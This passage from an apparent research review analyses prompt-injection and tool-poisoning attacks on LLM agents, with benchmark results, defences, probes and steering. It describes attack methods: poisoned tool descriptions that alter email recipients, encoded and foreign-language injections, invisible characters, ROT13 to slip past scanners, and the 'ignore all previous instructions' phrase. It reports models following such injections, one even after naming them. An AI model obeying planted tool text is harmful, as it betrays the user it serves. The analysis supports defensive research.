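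These low rates are striking because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test attacks from the same catalogue, through the same steps, which made the test easier. Liu notes that earlier work found that splitting one source into training and test data inflates detectors' scores. Halloran's fine-tuned models had that advantage and still failed to refuse more than half of the attacks. The last column shows that the examples did contain useful information, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 95% of attacks when shown the most similar examples. That method benefits even more from the shared source because it works by finding similar examples.

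Halloran trained only the equivalent of the four-model test's "all" version, so these results can't be used to calculate C or G. They do show that training on a kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to it, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a small G.

The results are also less relevant to tool poisoning than the mention of MCP suggests. The 2025 paper demonstrates an attack through a web page, which reaches the agent as tool output, but all of the training and test attacks are requests from the user. A model that refuses them has learned that certain file operations are dangerous, whoever asks. In the weather example, the user's request is innocent and an added advertisement isn't obviously dangerous, so this caution would help little.

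### When an ASR of zero means nothing

Halloran also tested the models on 171 harmless requests, and the fine-tuned versions accepted nearly all of them on all ten attempts. Studies of agents need a similar check, because whatever makes an agent fail at its job can also make it fail to carry out an attack.

*Defense Composer* gives an extreme example. It tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to treat everything in one marked slot as data, on AgentDojo tasks with attacks in the tool outputs. The model completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks (5%), so its attack success rate of 0% over 240 attacked runs may not reflect resistance to the attacks.

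The researchers also tested the Llama model that Meta-SecAlign is built on, without the defence. It had the same ASR of 0% and the same utility of 5%, so the result can't be attributed to the defence training.

Their agent software expected each tool call in a fixed format. In their example, the user asked the undefended Llama model to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions in it. The model wrote a plan in ordinary prose, which the software couldn't read as a tool call, so no tool ran. The model then answered that the rent would go up. An agent that never calls a tool can't send an attacker's email either. In Li and Zhao's tests, a Meta-SecAlign model of the same size failed at the first step of only 5% of AgentDojo tasks, so the format probably caused the failure. The researchers left the undefended model out of their main comparison.

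However, low utility doesn't prove that a defence is useless. The same paper tested a combination of four defences that work around the model instead of changing its training. The combination also had an ASR of 0% and a utility of 5%, partly because one defence removed information that another needed. Fixing this raised utility to 35% and kept ASR at 0%.

An untrained model's low utility can also make attack training look less effective than it is. On *ToolHazard*'s own benchmark, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model completed only 38% of the users' tasks and had an ASR of 25.05%. The researchers think it resisted some attacks because it was poor at following instructions. Clean training raised its utility to 69%, but also raised its ASR to 32.41%. Training on all six wrappers kept utility at 71% and brought ASR down to 22.76%. The attack training seems to have lowered ASR by only 2.29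 points when compared with the untrained model, but by 9.65 points when compared with the clean-trained model, which was about equally capable.

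## Whether models judge text by where it comes from

A model can have a low ASR and high utility either because it recognises attack wording or because it checks who gave the instruction. To tell which, researchers have to vary the wording and the source separately. Suppose the instruction is to end every mail with a line about the weather service. It can come from the user, who has the right to decide this, or from the weather tool's description, which has no such authority. The wording can be plain or wrapped in capitals and warnings. The table shows what a model that had learned only attack wording (a cue-learner) and a model with perfect source discipline would do in each case.

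| Wording | From the user | From the weather tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Both obey | Cue-learner obeys, disciplined model ignores |
| Attack-like | Cue-learner ignores, disciplined model obeys | Both ignore |

The models differ only on plain instructions from the tool and attack-like ones from the user, and standard tests rarely include either.

With all four cells, the two influences can be measured. If p(s, w) is the probability that the model obeys an instruction from source s in wording w, the average effects of source and wording are

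$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\big[p(\text{user}, w) - p(\text{tool}, w)\big], \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\big[p(s, \text{plain}) - p(s, \text{attack-like})\big].$$

Real models fall somewhere between the cue-learner (S = 0, W = 1) and the disciplined model (S = 1, W = 0).

Most experiments vary where text appears in the prompt (the channel) and treat that as its source. In tool poisoning, the channel is only a rough substitute for the source, because a tool's description has authority over that tool but not over others.

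### The Safety Asymmetry Score

Mohammed Sameer Syed and Rozhin Yasaei ran the largest experiment of this kind on tool text in *Same Payload, Different Channel*. They tested ten open-weight models ranging from 21 billion to 671 billion parameters. They classed five as general and five as "agent-native", meaning that the developer's documentation presents tool or agent use as a main goal of training.

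Their 98 cases consist of 50 poisoned descriptions, 24 injections in tool outputs and 24 shadowing attacks. Each case contains a malicious action, such as reading a secret key, and an invented reason for it. The researchers put this text either on the tool side or in the user's message, and defined the Safety Asymmetry Score as

$$\text{SAS} = \text{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{chat}}.$$

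A positive score means that the model obeys the text more often when it comes from a tool.

This first version has a flaw. The model had tools to call in the tool condition but none in the chat condition, where another language model judged whether its written reply complied. The researchers therefore added a control, chat+T, with the malicious text in the user's message and the same tools available. An attack now counted as successful in both conditions only if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. The corrected score is

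$$\text{SAS}_{\text{trust}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{tool}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{chat}+T}.$$

The correction reverses the result for Qwen3 Next 80B. The model complied with 41.5% of instructions on the tool side and 16.0% in a chat without tools, which looks like excessive trust in tools. But when it had tools to call, it complied with 83.7% of the same instructions in the user's message, so its score fell from +25.5 points to −42.2.

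The next table gives average compliance for each group. The tool-side figures are averages of the paper's results for individual models.

| Where the malicious text was | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, no tools available | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| User's message, tools available | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| Tool description or tool output | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| System message | 49.7% | 56.5% |

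When the researchers left out the malicious text but kept the tools, no model made the malicious call.

On average, agent-native models followed an instruction 11.6 points less often when it came from the tool side than when it came from the user's message, and general models 35.8 points less often. Syed and Yasaei describe this as a difference in how much the groups trust tool metadata. But both groups followed tool-side instructions about equally often, and nearly all of the 24.2-point gap arises because agent-native models followed instructions in the user's message much less often. The gap may therefore reflect less trust in users rather than more trust in tools.

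The size of the gap is also uncertain. Scores for the five agent-native models range from −42.2 to +10.5. If each model counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −3 to +51 points. The paper's regression gives a much narrower interval that excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with so much variation among so few models.

### What counts as an attack in the user's message

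A model that judged text by its source would obey the user and ignore the tool, so it would score close to −100 points. By that standard, the general models' −35.8 is the better result, although they still obeyed two-fifths of the instructions that came from the tool.

However, the user's message is an imperfect example of a trusted source, because some of the requests are dangerous whoever makes them. A careful model might refuse to send a secret key to a stranger even if the user asked. The wording of the printed examples also differs between channels, although the paper describes the malicious text as identical down to the byte. In the mail example, the tool description orders the model to change the recipient, while the user's message says "please instead address it to" the attacker's address, which reads like an ordinary change of mind. The description also says when to apply the rule,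 a condition the researchers deliberately left out of the chat versions. Some of the difference in results between channels may therefore come from wording.

The system-message control was meant to show how much authority the models give tool text relative to other channels. Both groups of models obeyed the malicious text more often in the system message than on the tool side, as the instruction hierarchy would predict. But they obeyed it less often in the system message than in the user's message, by 21 points for the general models, although the hierarchy ranks the system message highest. The channel therefore affected how often the models obeyed, but not in the order the hierarchy sets.

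Another control presented the poisoned description as catalogue text for a tool that the model could not call, while a legitimate tool that could carry out the attack stayed available. Compliance fell from 53.3% to 25.5% in agent-native models and from 46.1% to 26.3% in general models. Models clearly give a description less authority when it is only catalogue text, but they still complied with about a quarter of the attacks.

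### Descriptions compared with tool outputs

Syed and Yasaei also compare attacks in tool descriptions with attacks in tool outputs. Against agent-native models, attacks in descriptions succeeded 53.3% of the time and attacks in outputs 6.7%. Against general models, the figures were 46.0% and 16.7%. Attacks in descriptions succeeded more often in nine of the ten models. They conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

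This comparison uses different attacks for each channel, 50 in descriptions and 24 in outputs, although the paper describes them as the same payload. The attacks written for descriptions may be stronger. The control in the user's message partly checks this, because it puts both sets of attacks in the same place. These percentages come from the paper's counts, with tools available in every case.

| Models and attacks | In the user's message | On the tool side | Share of success retained |
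|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, description attacks | 60.4% | 53.3% | 88% |
| Agent-native, output attacks | 26.1% | 6.7% | 26% |
| General, description attacks | 90.1% | 46.0% | 51% |
| General, output attacks | 43.3% | 16.7% | 38% |

The description attacks were much stronger than the output attacks, even in the user's message. For agent-native models, the channel still has a large effect after allowing for this. Moving the attacks from the user's message to the tool side lowered the success of description attacks by only 7 points, while output attacks lost 19 points from a much lower start. The evidence for general models is mixed, because description attacks kept a larger share of their success but lost more points (44 against 27). The conclusion about instructions and data therefore fits agent-native models much better than general ones.

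An attack's success also depends on whether its text suits the channel. For the *MCPTox* benchmark, Wang and colleagues took attacks that InjecAgent places in tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the moved attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions. The researchers think the moved attacks failed because they didn't tell the model when to act. "Send this file" makes some sense as the latest thing a model has read, but in a list of tools, nothing indicates when to follow it. A fair comparison of the two channels would need attacks that make sense in both.

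### Changing the wording in a fixed channel

*MCPTox* also tests the effect of wording when the attack stays in the tool description. Wang and colleagues added one of two familiar openings to each attack, either a tag marking the text as important or an order to ignore all previous instructions. Across 20 model settings, these raised the average attack success rate by just 2.0 and 2.6 points. Most of the models seem to have been neither especially susceptible to these phrases nor trained to resist them.

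Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, was an exception. Attacks that altered an argument in a legitimate tool call succeeded 47.7% of the time in their basic form, 6.4% with the "important" tag, and 53.7% with the order to ignore previous instructions. The source and the malicious rule were the same throughout. A model that relied on cues in the wording, rather than on the source, would behave this way if its training had covered the tag but not the other phrase. That explanation is a guess, because nothing is known about what Anthropic trained the model on. A developer who tested only the tagged version would have thought the model nearly safe from this attack.

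Formatting can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *ToolHazard* reports that attacks in tool outputs succeed substantially more often when the tool returns free-form text than when it returns structured text (JSON or YAML), and suggests that the structure marks the text as data. This effect offers little help with tool descriptions, which are free text.

Ye and colleagues found the largest effect of wording in a study of forged reasoning. They wrote text in the style of a model's private reasoning, arguing that a harmful request was allowed, and put it in the user's message. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they had another model rephrase the same argument without the target model's style, success fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, as long as they were written in that style.

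Legitimate instructions show a similar pattern. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) moved instructions about how to carry out a task between the system message, the user's message and tool text in 192 sessions. Position accounted for only about 9% of the variation in whether models complied, and the content of the instruction mattered about four times as much.

### What this implies for injection-resistant training

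Syed and Yasaei did not test any defences. They scored models as the developers had already trained them, so the scores can't show whether injection-resistant training creates source discipline. "Agent-native" refers to how a developer presents a model, not to whether the model was trained on attacks.

GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, was the only model whose corrected score was positive by more than the margin of error. It obeyed the description attacks 64.0% of the time in tool descriptions and 38.7% in the user's message, and it obeyed the output attacks 5.6% of the time in tool outputs. OpenAI's message format for this model ranks tool definitions above the user and tool outputs last. A model trained to follow this instruction hierarchy would behave much like this. But the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, which uses the same format, showed a difference of less than 3 points on the same attacks, so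 the ranking may not be the reason.

The score could still help test a defence if it were measured before and after training. If training taught the model to recognise attack wording, compliance should fall for instructions in the user's message as well as those on the tool side, and the corrected score might hardly change. If training taught the model to judge instructions by where they come from, only tool-side compliance should fall. *The Illusion of Role Separation* reports a similar test on chat messages, in a pilot with GPT-3.5, and found the first pattern. A test on tool descriptions would also need legitimate instructions, such as how to write a city's name, because a model that ignored every description would otherwise get an ideal score.

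### Attack signals inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model misidentifies the source of an instruction or identifies it correctly and obeys anyway. Researchers therefore look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers.

Syed and Yasaei trained probes to distinguish the 50 poisoned-description attacks from harmless versions of the same length. They matched the lengths because their first probes scored 100% using length alone. They then trained probes on one channel and tested them on the other. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would score 50%.

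| Layer (of 80) | Within user messages | Within tool text | User messages to tool text | Tool text to user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 87% | 56% | 75% |
| 32 | 99% | 93% | 50% | 80% |
| 48 | 95% | 93% | 59% | 60% |
| 64 | 95% | 91% | 50% | 55% |

Probes trained on user messages were almost useless on tool text at every layer. Probes trained on tool text worked fairly well on user messages in the earlier layers and fell to about chance only at layer 64. In GPT-OSS 120B, transfer accuracy averaged about 50% through the middle of the network, although accuracy within each channel was at least 94%.

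Linear probes were correct about nine times out of ten within a channel, so the researchers' claim that they miss the models' safety signal seems too strong. But the probes didn't find a signal common to both channels, and training on one channel might teach a model resistance that depends on features that don't appear in another. The model may not, however, use the same pattern that a probe uses to separate its examples.

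Activation patching tests whether a signal affects what the model does. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of an attacked prompt into a harmless prompt, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. They measured the effect by comparing the patched model's next-word probabilities, p̂, with those from the original attacked and harmless prompts:

$$\Delta = \cos(\hat{p},\, p_{\text{attacked}}) - \cos(\hat{p},\, p_{\text{harmless}}).$$

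A positive value means the output moved towards the attacked one. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, copying the harmless activation into the attacked prompt and swapping the two terms. In Llama, both versions gave about +0.09 at layers 48 and 64 and no clear effect at layer 32. In GPT-OSS, patching restored 8% of the attack's effect at the first layer, rising to 100% at the last.

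Activations in later layers carry information that changes the output, but there is little evidence that it changes the model's choices. In 44 of the 50 Llama cases, the attacked and harmless prompts led to the same first token. In the other six, patching at the later layers switched the choice five times, and patching in reverse switched it all six times. The 100% at the last layer of GPT-OSS was inevitable, since only the conversion into words comes after that layer.

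Copying a whole activation also copies everything else in it, including the topic and the choice of tool. The experiment compares attacked prompts with harmless ones, so it can't show that the model represents who is speaking.

### Whether models represent the source

Ye and colleagues trained probes for that purpose. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles, including user and tool, and trained the probes to tell the roles apart. Because the wording didn't vary, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then put real users' messages inside tool markers. On four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. Web pages reach an agent as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command had the lowest probe scores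 for user text, and 70% of the time when it had the highest.

That relationship could be a coincidence of wording, and an earlier attempt to confirm it by changing activations was inconclusive. *Steering role confusion*, a later LessWrong post, had more success with gpt-oss-20b. It compared the same malicious command after a false label calling it user text and after one calling it tool text, and computed the average difference in activations. Adding this difference to the command's activations raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the activations of a command that had been working lowered success to almost zero. The experiment covered one model and one kind of attack, with 50 attempts at each steering strength.

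*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the opposing evidence. The researchers kept a command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", the same but varied whether the user asked the model to execute it or summarise it as a note, and whether it was in quotation marks. They trained a probe to distinguish commands to execute from commands to summarise, using examples where quotation marks went with one role, and tested it on examples where they went with the other. A probe that relied on the punctuation would have failed, but this one scored about 0.92 on two models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

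The two findings are compatible because the probes measured different things. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the user's message contained the whole text, and the user said what to do with the command. It is easier for a model to interpret that request than to identify a message as coming from a tool when it sounds like the user.

A model can also identify a text's role without acting on it. Yu and colleagues changed which tool Qwen2.5-7B chose by editing its activations along the role direction. Edits in the later layers switched up to 98% of choices. But in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with attacks in tool outputs, edits along the same direction left the attack success rate near its starting level of 34.6%. Edits along a direction derived from successful and failed attacks on those tasks cut it to 21.2%. Directions worked poorly outside the channel they came from. One learned from controlled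 tool outputs reduced the attack success rate there from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a related split among five ways of detecting injections from a model's internals. On Qwen3.6-35B, a method that looks for the presence of an injection scored 0.90 on failed attacks and 0.64 on successful ones, on the same scale. A method that tracks how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's task scored 0.69 on failed attacks and 0.95 on successful ones. They also cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which a probe flagged 634 injected turns. In 47% of these, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Training that improves recognition may therefore change behaviour little.

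### Steering models away from poisoned descriptions

Activation steering turns such findings into a defence by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting one, as it runs, without changing its weights. Microsoft's *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applied it to every token of every tool output. Across five open-weight models, the success rate of held-out attacks fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The signal for who is speaking was causally linked to following injections in one model but not in another, so the method has to find a suitable pattern for each model from its behaviour.

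*CounterSteer* assumes that attackers can't change tool definitions. It only partly stopped attacks that altered an argument in a legitimate call. Russinovich found that the decision to use the attacker's argument became readable only as the model wrote that argument, after it had processed the tool text. *MCPTox* found that poisoned descriptions that altered an argument in this way were the most successful kind, with an average attack success rate of 46.7%.

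*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tests steering directly on poisoned descriptions, using *MCPTox* and Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. It compares three methods. The simplest uses the average difference between two sets of activations. The second filters such a difference through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The third uses a small additional network to produce a different adjustment for each input.

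The fixed patterns could substantially change resistance, but the gains were "not simply more refusal". The simplest method often made the attack less salient to the model. The second method often broke loops in which the model's reasoning kept reinforcing the malicious instruction. The third method could give stronger protection, but it was sensitive to which outputs it was trained to produce and to being applied too strongly.

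These effects can all occur without the model getting better at judging who may give an instruction. If steering makes the weather tool's rule about mail less noticeable, it may also make the note on how to write the city's name less noticeable. The researchers therefore want defence rates reported together with checks on how a defence works and tests on harmless tasks.

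## Encoded and multilingual instructions

Encoded and foreign-language attacks are a natural held-out test of whether training taught the model to recognize trigger words, because they remove the familiar English words but keep the same instruction and source.

These attacks require different abilities from the model. It has to decode Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Invisible characters don't show on screen, so a person sees an ordinary description while the model receives extra text, which may also be encoded. To follow a translated instruction, the model only needs to know the language. In mixed-language text, such as an English description that ends with one Finnish sentence, the change of language could become a cue that the text contains an injection.

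Encoding is a weaker test for surface cues than it looks. When a model decodes a Base64 string, the English order reappears in its own reasoning, capitals included, and a model that distrusts those words can react then. A translation doesn't bring them back unless the model happens to put it into English first. (Encoding can also hide an instruction from people who review tool descriptions, but that is a separate question from whether the model obeys it.)

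### Understanding and obeying

An attack in Base64 can fail because the model didn't understand it, or because the model understood it and ignored it. If a model never carries out an order it hasn't understood, then

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{understands}).$$

Suppose one model understands 20% of the encoded attacks and obeys half of those, while another understands 80% and obeys one in eight. Both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, but only the second resists most of the attacks it understands. If a later version of the first model understood 80% of the attacks and still obeyed half of those, its ASR would rise to 40%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warns generally against mistaking a lack of ability for security.

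Training can also make a model look more resistant than it is. Fine-tuning that damaged a model's ability to read Base64 would lower its ASR on Base64 attacks without teaching it which instructions have authority. A fair test therefore has to measure understanding separately, before and after training. The simplest control is to ask the model to decode or translate the text without acting on it. If it succeeds with probability u, the chance that it obeys an attack it understands is ASR/u. A harmless sentence of similar length and difficulty is safer for this control, because a model might refuse to decode something that looks like an attack.

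This control can make a model look more resistant than it is, because a model that can decode a string when asked may not do so otherwise. In that case, u is too high and ASR/u is too low.

When an attack is translated or encoded, a fall in attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model understood the attack less well or that it was less likely to obey an attack it understood. A rise is easier to interpret. Translation or encoding rarely makes an attack easier to understand, so a rise usually means that the model has become more likely to obey. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tested false claims aimed at payment agents in ten languages. The attack succeeded 80.6% of the time in English and 100% in German, and better comprehension of German is unlikely to explain the difference. The 44.4% rate in Russian could reflect either factor. It could also be partly a grading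 error, because the automatic grader relied on English words and missed some successes in other languages.

*IndicJR* (2026) reports a fall in attack success that probably came from models understanding the requests less well. It tested jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safety rules, in South Asian languages. When the answer had to be in a fixed format, average success was 75.5% in the native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two. The falls were concentrated in open-weight models, and the researchers attribute them to how those models break unfamiliar spellings into tokens.

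Models also differ in how readily they follow ordinary instructions in each language. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), Gemini never followed one instruction in English and always followed it in Mandarin. Claude Haiku's score on another instruction rose from 0.50 to 1.00 in Mandarin, but the translation had also put the word "prefer" in bold, which may have contributed to the rise. A second control would therefore have the user give the same instruction in the same language as the tool description. If the model ignores an instruction in Finnish even when it comes from the user, ignoring it in a tool description is weak evidence that the model resists injection.

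### A test with invisible characters

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) came close to measuring the two factors separately. The user's message contained a trivia question and an instruction, written in invisible characters, to give a different answer. Graves used two encodings, one with eight invisible characters per letter and the other with one, and tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models with and without the ability to run Python. In different versions of the test, the system message gave no hint, said that a hidden instruction was present, or explained the whole encoding.

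Without hints or Python, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With Python but no hints, the rates were 0% to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 obeyed 100% of the time on the one-character code, and GPT-5.2 about 70% of the time on the eight-character code. GPT-5.2 almost never obeyed the other code. A researcher who had tested it without hints would have found nearly perfect resistance in a model that usually obeyed once it could read the text. (The hints may also have made the hidden instruction look authorised, since they came from the system message.)

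In another condition, the hidden text began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Graves reports that this wording lowered GPT-5.2's compliance from 11.8% to 6.1% and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%. But these averages aren't comparable, because the average for the ordinary instruction covers every hint level, including no hint, while the average for the attack-like one covers only cases with the full explanation. Sonnet's increase disappears when the cases without hints are left out.

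With Python and the full explanation, GPT-5.2 followed the ordinary instruction about 70% of the time and the attack-like one about 25% of the time, on the code it could read. If it understood both equally well, it understood at least 70% of the hidden texts, so it obeyed at most about 36% of the attack-like instructions it understood. The familiar phrase reduced compliance even though it was hidden until the model decoded it, as one would expect if decoding brings surface cues back.

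### Poisoned descriptions in other languages

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the largest test of these families in tool definitions. The researchers connected agents to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 software frameworks. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made a harmful call or contacted the attacker's address. They trained none of the models themselves.

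| Attack in the tool definition | ASR |
|---|---|
| Poisoned descriptions of all kinds | 29.2% |
| Chinese or German text, presented as a compliance rule | 66.0% |
| Invisible characters | 0% (0 of 209 runs) |

The first figure excludes one framework whose agents rarely completed the harmful calls. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude from the second figure that safety training is weaker in other languages than in English. That may be true, but the Chinese and German attacks also used a wrapper that made the theft sound like a required compliance step, and many of the attacks counted in the 29.2% did not. Testing the same wrapper in English would have shown how much of the difference came from the language.

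Some models resisted the foreign-language attacks. Claude Fable 5 complied in only 2 of 465 runs across all the attacks, so it complied with the Chinese and German ones at most twice. Current leading models read both languages well, so it probably didn't resist because it failed to understand the instructions. But the resistance carried over from English only if Anthropic's training against prompt injection left out those languages, which the experiment can't establish.

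The zero ASR for invisible characters is much less reassuring, because a model that cannot decode the hidden text scores zero even if it would obey the instructions in it. Shaikh and Montaruli say the models either failed to decode the text or did not treat it as an instruction. The first seems more likely. The legitimate server offered tools for files and web requests but none for running code, and the models Graves tested almost never obeyed hidden text without hints and a way to run code.

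The same researchers also built a simple scanner for tool descriptions that relied only on surface cues. It checked for text encoded in Base64 or hexadecimal, and it missed every encoded attack because those attacks used ROT13.

No known study tests how a model responds to encoded or non-English instructions in tool definitions before and after injection-resistance training. In the nearest result, from *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), poisoned descriptions in ordinary English worked about as well on Meta-SecAlign models as on undefended Llama models of the same sizes. If training gives no protection against English attacks in tool descriptions, it has no resistance to carry over to those in other languages.

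Many evaluations do not vary the language. Gong and colleagues tested their defence on unfamiliar datasets that changed the task but not the language or encoding. *INFUSE* (2026), a recent benchmark of injections against agents, is entirely in English. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), which trains a separate detector for poisoned descriptions, also uses only English data, although it notes that many tool descriptions are in Mandarin.

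### Tool outputs and user messages

Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested translated attacks in tool outputs. An automated search had produced English instructions that made Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number after reading an email. The researchers translated these into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of them less successful, especially the strongest. Some weak ones became more successful, most of all in Chinese.

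The drops in attack success after translation are weak evidence that Gemini was more resistant to attacks in other languages. The search had tuned the English wording until it worked, so almost any rewording would probably have weakened the best attacks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 against injections, but the researchers ran the translated attacks only on the undefended Gemini 2.0. Running them on both models would have come close to testing whether the training carries over to other languages, though only for attacks in tool outputs.

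The user's language, like the attacker's, can affect how often attacks succeed. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated the instructions in an agent security benchmark into 11 languages and left the agent's tools and environment in English. The benchmark combines prompt injection with other attacks, such as poisoned memory. For GPT-5-mini, the attack success rate rose from 32.7% in English to an average of 47.3% in the other languages. Translating the input back into English before giving it to the agent lowered the average to 40.4%, so about half of the increase remained.

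GPT-5-mini had probably received some instruction-hierarchy training, so this is some evidence that a trained model's resistance weakens outside English. But it is unclear whether the attacks were translated, because the paper's description of its method says the attack text stayed unchanged, while its discussion attributes the result to translated attacks. If the attacks stayed in English, the result applies to English attacks on people who write in other languages.

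Tests of models with known defences are scarcer and give mixed results. In Li and Zhao's set, which they built to expose failures, encoded attacks were the most successful against StruQ and SecAlign. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested META-SEA, an agent trained by a co-evolutionary method, in Chinese and English. The social engineering attacks used deception to manipulate the agent, with or without an added injection. The researchers conclude that the training carries over between languages. However, META-SEA's ASR in English was 41.3%, close to the 43.1% for GPT-5.4, which did not have this training.

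*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a clearer result for jailbreaks in user messages. It tests a defence built from English text on the same 100 harmful requests in English, Spanish and Chinese. Without the defence, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 12% of the Spanish requests, and the defence closed that gap. Llama 3 8B already refused harmful requests in the other languages, so its behaviour hardly changed. But these requests are harmful in any language and from any source, whereas an advertisement at the end of an email is not inherently harmful. To resist the weather attack in Finnish, a model would therefore have to carry over a judgement about who has the authority to give it instructions.

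A model's internal signals of an injection may carry over between languages more easily than between channels. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) translated AgentDojo into Chinese and trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect exposure to an injection. A probe trained only on English runs scored 0.975 out of 1 on English and 0.940 on Chinese. Syed and Yasaei's probes mostly failed when moved from user messages to tool text in the same language. The two studies used different models and attacks, and a model can detect an injection and still follow it. But the results suggest that training on English tool descriptions might protect a model against poisoned Finnish ones better than training on tool outputs in both languages would.

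## Conditional triggers and instructions aimed at other tools

Encoding and translation disguise instructions that would look suspicious in plain English. Conditional and shadowing attacks need less disguise, because harmless tool descriptions often include conditions ("use this when the user asks about the weather") and sometimes mention other tools.

A crude override is an instruction to drop the user's task and do something else. In the shadowing version of the weather attack, the agent still sends the email the user asked for, but with one extra line. The weather tool never runs, and the log contains a single call to the mail tool, which the user trusts and may have allowed to run without confirmation.

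### The three templates in MCPTox

Wang and colleagues built *MCPTox* from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They report 1,348 attack cases, but the counts for their three templates add up to 1,497, and the number differs across later papers. Each case pairs an innocent request with a poisoned tool, which is listed alongside a real server's tools in the system prompt. An attack succeeds only if the agent uses a legitimate tool to do the harm. The researchers chose this design partly because a host is more likely to restrict a new, unknown tool than one the user already relies on.

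| Template | What the user asks for | What the poisoned description adds | Cases | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit trigger | the poisoned tool's apparent function, such as the time | a harmful call to another tool first | 224 | 36.7% |
| Implicit trigger | something else, such as a new file | a harmful extra call before any such operation | 548 | 26.7% |
| Altered parameters | something else, such as sending an email | a changed argument in that call, such as the recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

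(The paper's results for individual models average about 31% for the explicit trigger, not 36.7%, but the order of the templates stays the same.)

Attacks that altered a parameter worked best. The researchers suggest that these are harder for a model to spot because the user wanted the call and only one value in it is wrong. They also require less of the model, which has to make that call anyway.

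Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 36.5% and was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%. Some of the low scores reflect limited capability rather than resistance to the attacks. Qwen3-8B's ASR was 14.0% with reasoning switched off and 41.8% with it on, and larger Qwen3 models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones.

Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. *MCPTox* concludes that existing safety training does not teach models to recognise harm done through legitimate tools. That seems right for these models, but refusals are a poor measure of source discipline. The best response to a rule that redirects the user's email is to ignore the rule and send the email to the right person. The benchmark counts that as "ignored", along with runs in which the model never took in the rule. It also counts an attack as failed if the agent calls the poisoned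 tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of failed attacks, even though the tool's description had influenced the agent in those runs.

### How newer models score

The models in *MCPTox* date from 2025 or earlier. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, including several newer ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The overall ASR was 22.9%, with individual models ranging from 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) to 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro, from 2024). Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 8 of 530 runs and explicitly refused in 223 (42%), citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes called the attack a prompt injection and then carried it out.

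The 45 scenarios in these tests include conditional triggers, references to other tools and shadowing, but the totals combine all kinds of attack. Each scenario accounts for at most 12 runs per model, so Opus 4.8's eight failures could all come from one attack family that usually succeeds against it. Fable 5 failed only twice, so its total could hide much less of a weakness like this.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. In *MCPTox*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average ASR of 34.3%. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of 32 cases with poisoned descriptions, command execution, code injection and data leakage attacks on the same model had success rates of 81% to 96%. The ten open-weight models in *Same Payload, Different Channel* had ASRs of 16% to 73% on that paper's own poisoned descriptions and 1.8% to 20.8% on 379 cases from *MCPTox*. Syed and Yasaei attribute the difference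 to their plainly named tools and conspicuous targets. The models ranked in a fairly similar order on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.62.

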